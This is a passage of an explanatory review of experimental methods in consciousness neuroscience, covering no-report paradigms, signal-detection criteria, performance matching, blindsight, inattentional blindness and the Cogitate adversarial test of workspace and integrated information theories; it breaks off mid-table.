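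Cohen and colleagues are the main dissenters. In their experiment, the response at 140 to 200 milliseconds did not rise sharply around the threshold. Filimonov and colleagues reply that the recordings do show a clear difference between the shortest interval and the others, and that the usual comparison of seen and unseen faces might have revealed the negativity.

This reply implies that the response follows the stimulus more closely than the experience, because it already grows between 17 and 33 milliseconds, and participants saw almost nothing at either interval. A better defence is that faces produce another negative wave at the same time, the N170, which can occur without awareness and may have hidden a smaller effect of seeing. Cohen and colleagues also added this analysis after the fact, using two electrodes. Comparing seen with unseen faces at the 50-millisecond interval would help,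 but this is possible only in the report condition, because without reports nobody knows which of those faces participants saw.

Whether the negativity depends on attention is also unsettled. Filimonov and colleagues cite experiments in which it did not depend on where or when people directed their attention, and one by Doradzińska and Bola in which it depended both on how much the stimulus stood out and on whether people needed it. In another experiment, the negativity was larger when people had to report less often, while the late positivity was larger when they had to report more often. Reporting may therefore affect the earlier negativity too, but in the opposite direction.

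An abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 meeting describes recordings of both rival candidates, the visual awareness negativity and the P3b. When people reported, the visual awareness negativity appeared at about 220 to 270 milliseconds. A negative wave over the front and middle of the head and a positive wave over the back followed, from about 320 to 550 milliseconds. The P3b appeared at 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a prompt to respond. On no-report trials, which a classifier sorted into seen and unseen, all of these signals except the P3b remained.

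The delayed P3b followed the prompt rather than the stimulus, which fits the view that it reflects the response. The abstract suggests that awareness may need a second stage after the visual awareness negativity. If so, the negativity would be a prerequisite or one part of a larger correlate. Removing the report cannot distinguish these options, because a prerequisite should also persist without a report, as the NCC proper does.

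### Networks that remain without a report

Kronemer and colleagues showed people faces near the threshold of vision and measured their pupil size, blinks and small eye movements. They trained a classifier on these measurements from trials with reports, then used it to sort trials without reports by whether the face was likely perceived. They found with fMRI that activity in much of the brain still differed between perceived and unperceived faces when people reported nothing. For perceived faces, activity rose in visual areas, in regions linked to arousal, such as the midbrain and thalamus, and in frontal and parietal networks linked to attention. It fell in the default mode network, a set of regions that tends to be less active when people concentrate on something outside themselves.

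The result is hard to reconcile with the view that all frontal activity comes from reporting, but the classifier may have contributed to it. Pupils widen when people become more alert, so sorting trials by pupil size also sorts them partly by arousal. The researchers showed that most of the results held after they excluded activity related to eye movements, so the movements themselves are an unlikely explanation. However, the remaining activity could still reflect a surge of alertness, possibly caused by perception, rather than perception itself.

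Recordings from electrodes inside the brain gave more restricted results. In *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*, Stockart, Msheik and colleagues (2025) recorded from 29 epilepsy patients who saw faint faces in three experiments. They tested whether perception works like a decision in which the brain gathers evidence until it has enough. If so, activity should climb faster on trials where people respond sooner. It did in visual cortex, the inferior frontal cortex and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes.

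They then carried decoders from one experiment to the next:

1. In the first experiment, patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face. The researchers trained decoders to tell seen from unseen faces using high-gamma activity.
2. In the second, patients answered only after a delay. The same decoders could tell seen from unseen faces in every region the researchers tested.
3. In the third, patients reported nothing. The faces had two intensities around the threshold, and the decoders could tell these apart in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex.

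The decoders were trained on reports of seeing, so their success in the third experiment suggests that the visual cortex carries the same signal whether or not the patient responds. It could also mean that the decoders had partly learned how strongly the visual cortex responds to a face, since a more intense face produces a stronger response than a less intense one even if the patient sees neither.

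The decoder's failure in the frontal cortex is weaker evidence than it looks, because intensity is a poor substitute for perception. Suppose patients saw 40 per cent of the fainter faces and 60 per cent of the stronger ones. A decoder that detected perception perfectly would still classify intensity correctly only 60 per cent of the time. One that detected perception correctly on 60 per cent of trials would be right about intensity on 52 per cent, which is very hard to distinguish from chance. The analysis could easily have missed a signal of perception in the frontal cortex. Michael Pereira, one of the researchers, listed the role of the prefrontal cortex among the open questions when Université Grenoble Alpes announced the results.

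The pattern was different for touch. Stockart and colleagues' review describes recordings from 30 patients who received weak electrical pulses to a nerve in the arm. High-gamma activity in parietal, motor and premotor areas changed with the strength of the pulse both with and without reports. Sustained activity in the parietal operculum, a region next to the sensory cortex for touch, best distinguished the pulses that patients felt from those they did not. So activity outside the visual system can also persist without a report, although here too the comparison without reports was between stimuli of different strengths.

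### People may still think about what they see

Ned Block (2019), in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, argues that subjects may still think about what they see when they don't have to report it. A bored monkey or person may notice that the image has changed, wonder about it or silently name it. Such thoughts follow perception, as a report does, and may well involve the prefrontal cortex. Cohen and colleagues accept that this limits every no-report paradigm, including theirs.

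The objection gives a reason to doubt that activity remaining without a report reflects conscious experience, because stray thoughts could be producing it, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the P3b disappears, since leftover thinking would have made a P3b more likely. In a later paper, Block applied the objection to monkey recordings like those of Kapoor and colleagues, arguing that what researchers decode from the prefrontal cortex may be thoughts about the moving patterns rather than the visual experience of them.

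A task can affect brain activity even when no immediate response is required. Stockart and colleagues recorded from inside the brains of nine patients as they watched a ring whose contrast changed several times. At one point, the same ring was visible or invisible depending on the contrast that had come before it. Patients did not have to respond then, but they had to report when the ring disappeared two seconds later. In both frontal and visual areas, high-gamma activity rose when the ring was invisible and fell when it was visible. Stockart and colleagues suggest that the ring's apparent absence had become important to the patients because they were waiting for it to disappear.

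Block's remedy is a "no-cognition" paradigm, in which the change in perception is so inconspicuous that nobody would think about it. Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015) had already come close to this by showing each eye a different field of randomly moving dots, so that perception switched between the eyes in a way people couldn't report. Frontal and parietal activity at these switches was negligible.

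However, a change too slight to notice may also barely alter the experience, as when one field of random dots replaces another that looks like it. In that case, no theory predicts much neural activity. The best version of the experiment would use images that look clearly different when people attend to them but prompt no thought when they don't. It would also have to show that people still experience the difference on the trials without thought, but asking them about it would make them think about it.

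### Whether reporting matters so much

Matthias Michel and Jorge Morales (2020), in *Minority reports*, defend the prefrontal theories by arguing that the need to report does not explain well why prefrontal activity differs between conscious and unconscious trials. In most contrastive experiments, people respond on every trial, pressing one button for "seen" and another for "unseen". Both kinds of trial therefore include a decision and a movement, which should largely cancel out when the trials are compared.

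This is right about pressing buttons, but people can do things with a seen stimulus that they cannot do with a missed one, such as recognising it as the target they were waiting for. They may answer "unseen" by default when they detect nothing. The no-report condition probably removes this further processing, so "report" is a misleading name for the confound.

Experimenters can test that explanation without removing the task. Dembski and colleagues describe an experiment on touch that compared two tasks with the same stimuli. In one, people tried to detect a faint touch, and the P3b differed between touches they felt and touches they missed. In the other, they compared the touch with a visual signal, so that feeling nothing was as informative as feeling something, and the P3b no longer differed. People responded and paid attention in both tasks, so this result is hard to explain with Michel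 and Morales's argument if the P3b is supposed to reflect consciousness. Their argument is more plausible for the prefrontal cortex as a whole, where some activity has remained through every change of task.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that no-report designs usually shrink prefrontal involvement substantially and leave activity in sensory areas largely intact. But most of these experiments still link some part of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, to conscious vision. Mudrik and colleagues think these findings count against both brain-wide broadcasting and the idea that sensory areas are enough.

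### Missing effects and changed experiences

No-report experiments often rely on a null result. Suppose a signal differs between seen and unseen stimuli by 6 microvolts with a report and by 0.5 without, and each figure has a standard error of 1. The data show that the difference shrinks without a report, but they don't show that it disappears, because they are compatible with a remaining difference of up to about 2.5 microvolts. If seeing contributes 2 microvolts and reporting the other 4, researchers who concluded that the difference had disappeared would wrongly exclude part of the NCC.

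Errors in sorting trials shrink any contrast, and they can be worse without a report. If people see half of the stimuli and an eye-based classifier puts 20 per cent of trials in the wrong group, the measured difference between the groups will be only 60 per cent of the true one. The report condition avoids this loss if people's answers are accurate, so part of the apparent effect of reporting could come from worse sorting in the no-report condition. Experimenters can correct for this by using the eye measures to sort the report trials as well, as Frässle and colleagues did. They still have to assume that the relation between the eye measures and experience stays the same without the task.

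That assumption leads to a harder problem, because people may attend less closely to a face that does not matter to their task, and so see it less clearly or on fewer trials. If the P3b disappeared because the experience had faded, the experiment would have removed the experience it was meant to preserve. Cohen and colleagues tried to prevent this by placing the green rings around the faces' position and keeping the ring task fairly easy, but they had no measure of how clearly people saw the faces.

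In *The response relevance of visual stimuli modulates the P3 component*, participants saw two stimuli in a row and rated how clearly they saw the first, which either did or did not matter for their response. The P3 changed with the first stimulus's relevance, but its average clarity rating was 3.85 on the four-point perceptual awareness scale in both conditions. Reduced clarity therefore does not explain the change in the P3. However, participants could never ignore the stimulus completely, because they had to rate it.

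Mudrik and colleagues hold that an experience must be available to the rest of the mind in order to exist. If they are right, an experiment that removed all access would remove the experience too. Existing no-report experiments separate seeing from the use people make of what they see, but they do not remove access. People watching for green rings could still say there was a face if asked, which by Block's own definition makes the face access-conscious.

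## Differences in task performance and in readiness to say "seen"

Most contrastive experiments still ask people what they saw, and the trials they call "seen" can differ from the others in ways that have little to do with reporting. People usually do better at the task on those trials, and which trials they call "seen" depends partly on how cautious they are. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people detect weak signals in noise, treats performance and caution as separate quantities.

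### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose a person has to say whether a faint square appeared. Neural activity is noisy, so the brain's evidence for a square varies from trial to trial, even when there is no square. The theory represents the evidence on each trial as a single number. On trials without a square, these numbers form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A square shifts the curve to the right by d′, the person's sensitivity. If d′ is small, the two curves overlap a lot, so the same number could easily have come from either kind of trial.

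The person therefore needs a cut-off, the criterion, and says "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Saying "seen" when there is a square is a hit, and saying it when there is none is a false alarm. If d′ is 1.5, raising the criterion has this effect:

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 1.5 | 50 per cent | 7 per cent |

The person now says "seen" much less often, although the square is exactly as detectable as before. Experimenters can work backwards from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

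d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Both rows of the table give a d′ of 1.5. The second formula measures how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between the two curves. This value is 0 in the first row and 0.75 in the second. A positive value means the person is conservative, or reluctant to say "seen".

Signal detection theory describes how evidence relates to answers, but it does not specify how much evidence accompanies a conscious experience. Someone who raises their criterion for saying "seen" may see just what they saw before and report it more cautiously. Such caution could explain why participants in the experiment by Stein and colleagues could still tell faces from houses on trials they called invisible.

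### Better performance on seen trials

Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco argue in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that researchers often neglect task performance as a confound. If people identify stimuli correctly more often on conscious trials than on unconscious ones, comparing the two may reveal the neural correlates of good perception rather than of conscious perception.

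If activity in a brain region equals the evidence in the example above and the criterion is 0.75, the activity will average about 1.9 for squares the person calls "seen" and 0.2 for squares they call "unseen". It will differ between the two conditions whether or not the region contributes to the experience, because sorting trials by the answer also sorts them by the strength of the evidence.

Analysing only the correct trials does not solve this. Suppose people have to choose between two shapes. They recognise the shape on 80 per cent of conscious trials and 20 per cent of unconscious ones, and guess on the rest. They will be right on 90 per cent of conscious trials and 60 per cent of unconscious ones. If the experimenter keeps only the correct trials, accuracy is 100 per cent in both groups, but people recognised the shape on eight ninths of the conscious trials that remain and only a third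 of the unconscious ones. Morales and colleagues therefore recommend finding conditions in which people perform equally well overall but differ in awareness.

### Equal performance, different awareness

Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, used metacontrast masking, in which the mask fits around the target's outline without covering it. They showed people a square or a diamond and asked which it was, then whether they had seen it or guessed. As the delay between target and mask grows, accuracy first falls and then recovers, so two different delays can produce the same accuracy. People were about equally accurate at 33 and 100 milliseconds, but they said they had guessed more often at 33. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight".

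Bownds (2006), in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*, reproduces Lau and Passingham's account of the fMRI results. Only a region in the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active at the longer delay. Parietal activity did not differ, even with lenient statistical thresholds. When Lau and Passingham instead compared correct with incorrect trials, they found differences across the ventral prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal cortex, a network much like the one earlier studies had linked to consciousness. They suggested that some of the parietal activity in those studies reflected performance.

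The result is consistent with higher-order theories, according to which sensory areas determine how well people perform and a further process, probably in the prefrontal cortex, determines what they are conscious of. Morales and colleagues report that Maniscalco and Lau replicated the behavioural effect in 2016 and found that models of this kind fitted it best.

Morales and colleagues use signal detection theory to explain how awareness could change without performance. In their example, positive evidence favours one stimulus and negative evidence the other. People choose according to the sign, and feel highly confident if the evidence is above 2 or below −2. The last two rows follow from their assumptions:

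| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence for the two stimuli | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 84 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Highly confident answers | 16 per cent | 52 per cent |

When signal and noise both double, the stimuli are no easier to tell apart, but the evidence is more often extreme. Experimenters have produced this pattern by increasing the number of moving dots in a display while keeping the same fraction moving together. People became more confident about the direction but no more accurate.

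The confidence cut-offs are two standard deviations from zero in condition A but only one in condition B, so someone who knew only the answers could not tell whether the evidence had spread out or the person had become less cautious. Morales and colleagues note that mixing the conditions at random helps, since people find it hard to change their criteria from one trial to the next. That makes a deliberate shift unlikely, but people might still feel surer about a denser field of dots without seeing its motion any more clearly.

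### What people take the question to ask

Two people can be equally cautious and still mean different things by "seen". Criterion content is the aspect of a stimulus on which someone bases an answer. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, argue that criterion content differed between Lau and Passingham's two delays. At 33 milliseconds, the visual system merges target and mask into one image. The shape itself is no longer visible, but four small black triangles remain where the two did not overlap. People can work out the shape from these triangles, but might well say they had "guessed" even if they saw the triangles clearly. At 100 milliseconds, they can see the shape itself.

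Jannati and Di Lollo first replicated the original effect with 30 students. They then gave 22 others a task in which the relevant feature stayed the same. The target was two columns of dots with one dot missing, and people said which column had the gap. In each of two pairs of delays with equal accuracy, people also said "seen" about equally often at both delays.

This is a serious but not decisive challenge to the original interpretation. The new stimuli differed from the old in more than the triangles. Reports of seeing also fell below accuracy at the short delays but not at the longer ones, so something like the original pattern may have remained.

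In a third experiment, Jannati and Di Lollo changed one phrase in the instructions, telling 11 people to press the "seen" button if they thought they saw the target rather than if they actually saw it. Reports of seeing rose markedly, but accuracy did not change. An experimenter sorting brain recordings by these answers would have put many similar trials in different groups, depending on the instruction.

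Bachmann extends the worry to the three-way division of the contrast into prerequisites, the NCC proper and consequences. People experience a stimulus as a combination of features and may judge only some of them when they answer. A person who glimpses a vague shape but takes the question to be about a recognisable face will say "no". If the experience builds up from coarse to detailed, as Bachmann thinks, an early brain response could underlie the vague stage, and researchers would mistake it for an unconscious prerequisite of the detailed one. A late response could also accompany an experience the experimenter didn't ask about, such as a faint impression that may remain after the image has gone.

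### Tests that leave less room for caution

Experimenters can reduce the influence of the criterion by using a two-alternative forced choice, in which people compare two options. If a square appears either on the left or on the right, for example, the person can choose the side with the stronger evidence without deciding how much evidence is enough to say "seen".

Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, replicated Lau and Passingham's experiment and found that the effect disappeared when they measured performance in this way, when they varied the criterion for awareness, and when they derived bias-free measures of both performance and awareness from confidence ratings. They concluded that relative blindsight in healthy people amounts to variations in response bias.

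*The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes a later experiment in which Peters and Lau showed people a faint tilted pattern in one of two intervals. People judged the tilt in each interval and bet on their judgements. The thresholds for accuracy and confidence were similar, so there was no evidence that healthy people could judge the tilt without being aware of it.

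If relative blindsight was only a difference in bias or in criterion content, the prefrontal activity may reflect the decision to say "seen". Jannati and Di Lollo point out that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is involved in perceptual decisions, and that the evidence people used at the longer delay may have been stronger. However, bets and confidence ratings are judgements about one's own performance, so finding no gap between performance and confidence does not rule out a gap between performance and experience.

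### What matching performance removes

Performance matching works only if awareness can change while performance stays the same. If being conscious of a shape helps people identify it, two conditions with equal accuracy will tend to have similar levels of awareness, leaving little difference in awareness to study. Jannati and Di Lollo relate their dot experiment, in which accuracy and reports of seeing mostly rose and fell together, to Cohen and Dennett's view that consciousness cannot be studied separately from its function. The result also fits global neuronal workspace theory, which links conscious access to better performance.

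Matching can also hide part of the correlate, since subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share. If activity in the visual cortex both determines accuracy and belongs to the NCC, conditions with equal accuracy may differ only in prefrontal activity. Lau and Passingham's scans are therefore weak evidence against a role for the visual cortex. They could count against the claim that visual activity is sufficient for experience, but only if that activity was the same at both delays while the experience differed.

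People can perform equally well in two conditions even when their brains process the stimulus differently. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, a 2025 EEG study, 30 people looked for an illusory triangle that was hard to see because of either a mask or the attentional blink. The researchers adjusted the mask until people did equally well in both conditions, but the brain mechanisms still differed. Morales and colleagues concede that matching performance almost certainly creates a difference somewhere else, since something has to make people less aware.

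### Blindsight as a natural experiment

Blindsight seems to separate performance from awareness far more than any mask does. Lau and Passingham observed that some patients are right about stimuli in their blind field more than 80 per cent of the time while believing that they are guessing.

Morales and colleagues describe a patient who was blind in only part of the visual field. Researchers adjusted the stimuli until the patient performed equally well in the blind and normal parts. Frontal and parietal areas were more active for stimuli in the normal part. The patient's confidence predicted accuracy better in the normal part, although it was better than chance in the blind part too. *A little history goes a long way* connects such findings to neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz's suggestion that visual signals may have to reach the prefrontal cortex to become conscious.

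This comparison has the strength of matching performance within one person. But it also compares damaged with intact visual cortex, so the prefrontal difference could result from weaker or abnormal signals from the damaged side. Morales and Lau (2018), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, warn that patients' brains often rewire themselves in peculiar ways, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Chalmers's definition also doesn't require a correlate to be sufficient for consciousness in a damaged brain.

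Researchers disagree about whether blindsight is unconscious. Brogaard and Gatzia contrast the view that patients perceive things unconsciously with the view that they have poor conscious vision. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that the patient SL had poor conscious vision.

A strict criterion could in principle produce the classic result. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time in a two-alternative forced choice has a d′ of about 1.2. If that person said "seen" only when the evidence was at least 3, they would say it for about 3.5 per cent of stimuli and almost never when there was no stimulus. They would seem blind from their reports, even though they chose correctly much more often than those reports would suggest.

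Caution alone explains the patient with both kinds of vision less convincingly, because that patient would have to be much more cautious about one part of the visual field than another despite doing equally well in both. A difference in the quality of the experience could explain this, since the patient might have some faint sensation in the blind part that does not seem to deserve the word "seeing". Blindsight would then still involve a large difference in experience, but not a contrast between consciousness and its complete absence.

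The classic description of blindsight may also fit only some patients. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke*, a 2026 study of people relearning to see after a stroke, found that performance and reported awareness in the blind field were strongly correlated before training. The researchers concluded that the classic description may not fit most of their participants. Even after six months of training, though, participants reported awareness on fewer than half of the trials, so their conscious vision was poor at best.

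### Moving the criterion on purpose

Even when the criterion has nothing to do with experience, it affects what experimenters find in the brain. In the example with a d′ of 1.5, the average evidence on trials with a square depends on both the person's answer and the criterion:

| Criterion | Average when the person says "unseen" | Average when the person says "seen" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.89 |
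| 1.5 | 0.70 | 2.30 |

When the person becomes more cautious, some trials move from "seen" to "unseen". These trials are the weakest of the "seen" ones but stronger than all those already called "unseen", so moving them raises both averages. An experimenter might conclude that the brain was doing more unconscious processing, although its response to the square had not changed.

In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with EEG. People watched a rapid stream of line textures, one of which might contain a square. In some blocks, they heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money whenever they missed a square. In others, they received the same penalty for false alarms. Sixteen people pressed a button when they saw the square, and another 26 used the perceptual awareness scale.

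| | Criterion (c) when misses cost money | Criterion (c) when false alarms cost money | Sensitivity (d′) in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | −0.30 | 0.73 | 2.12 and 2.39 |
| Awareness scale | −0.59 | 0.60 | 1.29 and 1.59 |

The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the EEG whether a square had been present, then sorted the trials by people's answers. After sorting, the classifier did better in the cautious blocks at 266 and 430 milliseconds after the texture appeared, but not at 137. The later times fall in the period when most proposed markers of consciousness occur. Without sorting, the penalties made no significant difference to the classifier's performance, so the effect came from how people's answers divided the trials.

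The effect was confined to the "unseen" trials in the experiment with the button press, but appeared mainly in the "seen" trials in the one with the awareness scale. Simulations suggested that this was because the squares were harder to detect in the second experiment. When the evidence is usually weak, the few trials that people call "seen" lie just above the criterion, so their average moves with it, as does the average of the few "unseen" trials just below the criterion when the evidence is usually strong. The same change in caution can therefore look like a change in conscious processing in one experiment and in unconscious processing in another.

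Fahrenfort and colleagues take the result as evidence that the awareness scale does not protect against criterion shifts. People's ratings did shift, even though the researchers told them to keep answering according to their experience. But the researchers also told them to choose the lowest point only if they were completely convinced that there was no square, which concerns certainty rather than experience. People who use the scale without such instructions, and without losing money for particular answers, may have steadier criteria.

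The penalties may have changed what people saw, though that seems unlikely. Roughly two thirds of the consciousness researchers polled at a conference said they did not think shifts caused by payoffs of this kind changed conscious perception. To detect a shift, experimenters need trials without a stimulus, because without them a higher hit rate could mean either better detection or less caution.

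### Choosing trials or people afterwards

Experimenters often decide which trials or people count as "unaware" only after collecting the data. This can create the appearance of unconscious processing through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme on a second measurement. Fahrenfort and colleagues list this problem among the main criticisms of subjective measures, citing a 2017 review by Shanks.

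Suppose that 100 people can all see a hidden word well enough to identify it 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Each takes a test with 40 trials. By chance, about 13 of them will score 50 per cent or less. These 13 can see the word as well as everyone else, and would average 60 per cent if they took the test again. But if the experimenter classes them as unaware, and then finds that the word speeds up their answers in another task or activates their visual cortex, the word will seem to have affected them unconsciously.

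In practice people do differ in ability, so a low score is partly bad luck and partly poor vision. If x is a person's score, M is the group's average and r is the test's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, the best estimate of the person's true accuracy is

M + r(x − M)

If a group averages 60 per cent on a test with a reliability of 0.5, people who score exactly 50 per cent have an average true accuracy of 55 per cent. Experimenters can check for this gap by selecting people with one test and measuring their awareness with a second. A longer test also reduces the gap because its scores depend less on luck.

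The same thing happens with single trials. Suppose someone sees 900 of 1,000 stimuli and presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time. They will label 140 trials "unseen", but they saw the stimulus on 45 of these, almost a third. The problem is worst when people see nearly every stimulus, because there are then many seen trials to mislabel and few trials that are really unseen.

### People who say they noticed nothing

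The criterion matters especially in research on inattentional blindness, where each person can give only one useful answer before they start to expect the stimulus. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by testing about 25,000 people online and analysing each group's answers as if they came from a single observer.

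In the first of five experiments, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the edge of the display for 200 milliseconds. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people had to say which side the line had been on, 63.6 per cent were right (d′ = 0.51). In a larger version, even the 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance (d′ = 0.34).

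Longer exposure did not make people fully aware of the stimulus. In the last experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who said they had not noticed the shape still judged its colour (d′ = 0.12) and form (d′ = 0.23) slightly better than chance, but not which side it had been on.

Nartker and colleagues also asked some people whether they had noticed anything when there was nothing to notice, which let them calculate a criterion. In the last experiment, 71 per cent of people said "yes" when there was an extra shape and about 7 per cent when there was not, giving a c of 0.45. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 84 per cent would have said "yes" when there was a shape and 16 per cent when there was not. People may have been reluctant to say "yes" because they were unsure that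 what they saw counted as unusual, or worried that noticing it would suggest they had neglected their task.

We cannot tell from the group results how many people saw something. In the first experiment, about 27 per cent of those who denied noticing the line could have known where it was while the rest guessed, which would make 63.5 per cent of their answers correct (27 plus half of the remaining 73). Alternatively, nearly all of them could have had a little information. Nartker and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, in which inattention weakens awareness without abolishing it. They accept that the answers could instead reflect unconscious perception, as in the usual account of blindsight, but think that a deliberate judgement about a stimulus should count as evidence of consciousness unless there is a good reason to think otherwise.

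That presumption is debatable, but the results make it unsafe to treat people who say "no" as an unconscious control group. Some studies have defined inattentional blindness even more loosely. Nartker and colleagues cite an EEG experiment that classified people as inattentionally blind to an unexpected line pattern if they rated their confidence in having seen it at 3 or less out of 5. The experiment found the same early brain response in these people as in those who had noticed the pattern. As with the unnoticed words and letters, some of these people may have seen the pattern faintly, so the shared response could be a correlate of seeing it.

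## Comparisons that do not need unseen stimuli

Contrastive experiments depend on trials where people saw nothing, but caution, guessing and faint impressions make those trials hard to identify. Some researchers avoid this problem by showing full-contrast pictures that everyone can see, which Stockart and colleagues call the supraliminal approach. They vary the kind of picture, how long it stays on the screen or whether it matters for a task, and look for brain activity that changes as the experience should. If someone looks at a face for a second and a half, the activity underlying that experience should last about as long.

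A supraliminal experiment, which has no unseen condition, can find an experience without the neural activity proposed as its marker. That is evidence against the claim that the activity is necessary for the experience. But the experiment cannot show that the activity occurs only with consciousness. Signals in the optic nerve, for example, would pass most supraliminal tests because they also carry information about a face for as long as it is on the screen. A contrastive experiment can test whether the activity is sufficient, since it can find the activity without the experience.

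The approach also assumes that people experience a visible stimulus the whole time it is there. Pitts and colleagues gave the usual justification, that people can easily say what they see whenever someone asks. But this shows only that the information was available. Someone staring at a picture of a watch could name it at any moment, and might still spend half a second thinking about something else.

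### Reading content from a pattern

Supraliminal experiments rely heavily on decoding, because the average strength of a response reveals little about what someone sees. Suppose two electrodes record these invented values while a person looks at a face or a watch:

| | Face | Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode 1, soon after the picture appears | 6 | 4 |
| Electrode 2, soon after the picture appears | 4 | 6 |
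| Electrode 1, a second later | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Electrode 2, a second later | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The average across electrodes is the same for both pictures, so subtracting one picture's average from the other's gives zero. A classifier that subtracts electrode 2 from electrode 1 gets +2 for the face and −2 for the watch. A second later the activity has fallen by 80 per cent, but the result is still positive for the face and negative for the watch. If there is little noise, the classifier will rarely be wrong, even though the response seems to have mostly disappeared.

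Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, found something very similar in ten epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients looked at pictures of faces, watches, other objects and animals, each shown for 300 to 1,500 milliseconds. They pressed a button for rare targets, mainly pictures of clothing, and the researchers analysed only the trials without targets. By 800 to 900 milliseconds after a picture appeared, high-frequency activity had fallen by about 82 per cent from its peak.

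The pattern of activity in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, still distinguished faces from watches almost perfectly. Vishne and colleagues measured how often a classifier scored a randomly chosen face as more face-like than a randomly chosen watch. Between 100 and 900 milliseconds, it did so 99.8 per cent of the time on average, where chance is 50 per cent. Classifiers trained on the first response also worked on later activity, so the pattern was stable. For pictures shown for longer, the information disappeared about 230 milliseconds after the picture did.

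The prefrontal and parietal cortex also carried information about the pictures, but mostly from about 150 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared, however long it stayed. Peak scores there averaged about 84 and 86 per cent across pairs of categories. Having fewer prefrontal electrodes does not explain the difference, because the information in visual areas was still sustained when the researchers used equally few electrodes there. The prefrontal cortex could still have kept the information in places the electrodes missed, in slower rhythms, or in synaptic changes that produce no firing.

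Vishne and colleagues conclude that if experience is continuous, it may depend on the sustained patterns in visual areas, but if it consists of separate updates, the brief frontal and parietal patterns may fit it better.

The colour phi illusion is one reason to consider updates. Two discs of different colours flash one after the other in different places, and people see a single disc that moves and changes colour on the way. The brain has no information about the second colour until the second disc appears, so it must fill in the change afterwards. People may experience none of the sequence until the brain has processed both flashes, although other explanations keep experience continuous. Either way, the illusion requires only a short delay, so it does not show that one update can account for a second and a half of looking.

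### Methods that predict conclusions

Vishne's results fit both integrated information theory, which predicts lasting activity at the back of the brain, and most of workspace theory's predictions about the front. An experiment can therefore seem to support whichever theory the researchers had in mind.

This is a general problem. Yaron and colleagues (2022) collected 412 experiments for the ConTraSt database, each of which had been interpreted in light of at least one of four leading theories. The team could predict which theory an experiment supported from its methods alone.

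Researchers often find late frontal activity when participants report on every trial, and less of it when participants simply watch. If workspace theorists mostly use the first design and their opponents the second, both groups will accumulate support for their theories without disagreeing about the data. This pattern does not prove that anyone was biased, since theories about different aspects of consciousness call for different experiments. But it makes counting the studies in favour of each theory a poor way to compare them.

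Researchers often test a correlate proposed by a theory and assume that similar correlates will turn up in other senses and experimental designs. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* (2023) questions this habit and argues that a search for context-independent correlates is unlikely to succeed. If so, two experiments with different results might both be right about their own conditions.

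### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium tried to design an experiment for which two theories would predict different results. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories and neutral researchers agree on an experiment, and on which results would count against each theory, before anyone sees the results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested 256 people: 120 with fMRI, 102 with MEG and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the brain. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

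People looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, letters and made-up letters were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, faces and objects were irrelevant. People never had to judge which way a stimulus was facing or how long it lasted. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test helped confirm that people were conscious of the irrelevant stimuli, though it could not show that they experienced each one from beginning to end.

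The main predictions and results were:

| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where researchers can decode what people see | Best at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal activity. **Confirmed.** | In the prefrontal cortex. **Confirmed for category, but not for identity and barely for orientation.** |
| How the brain maintains what people see | Posterior activity for as long as the experience lasts. **Confirmed for category, but not for orientation.** | Prefrontal bursts when the stimulus appears and when it disappears. **Only the first burst found.** |
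| Which areas synchronise | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the experience lasts. **Not found.** | Prefrontal and category-selective areas, briefly. **Found only with a measure that was not preregistered.** |

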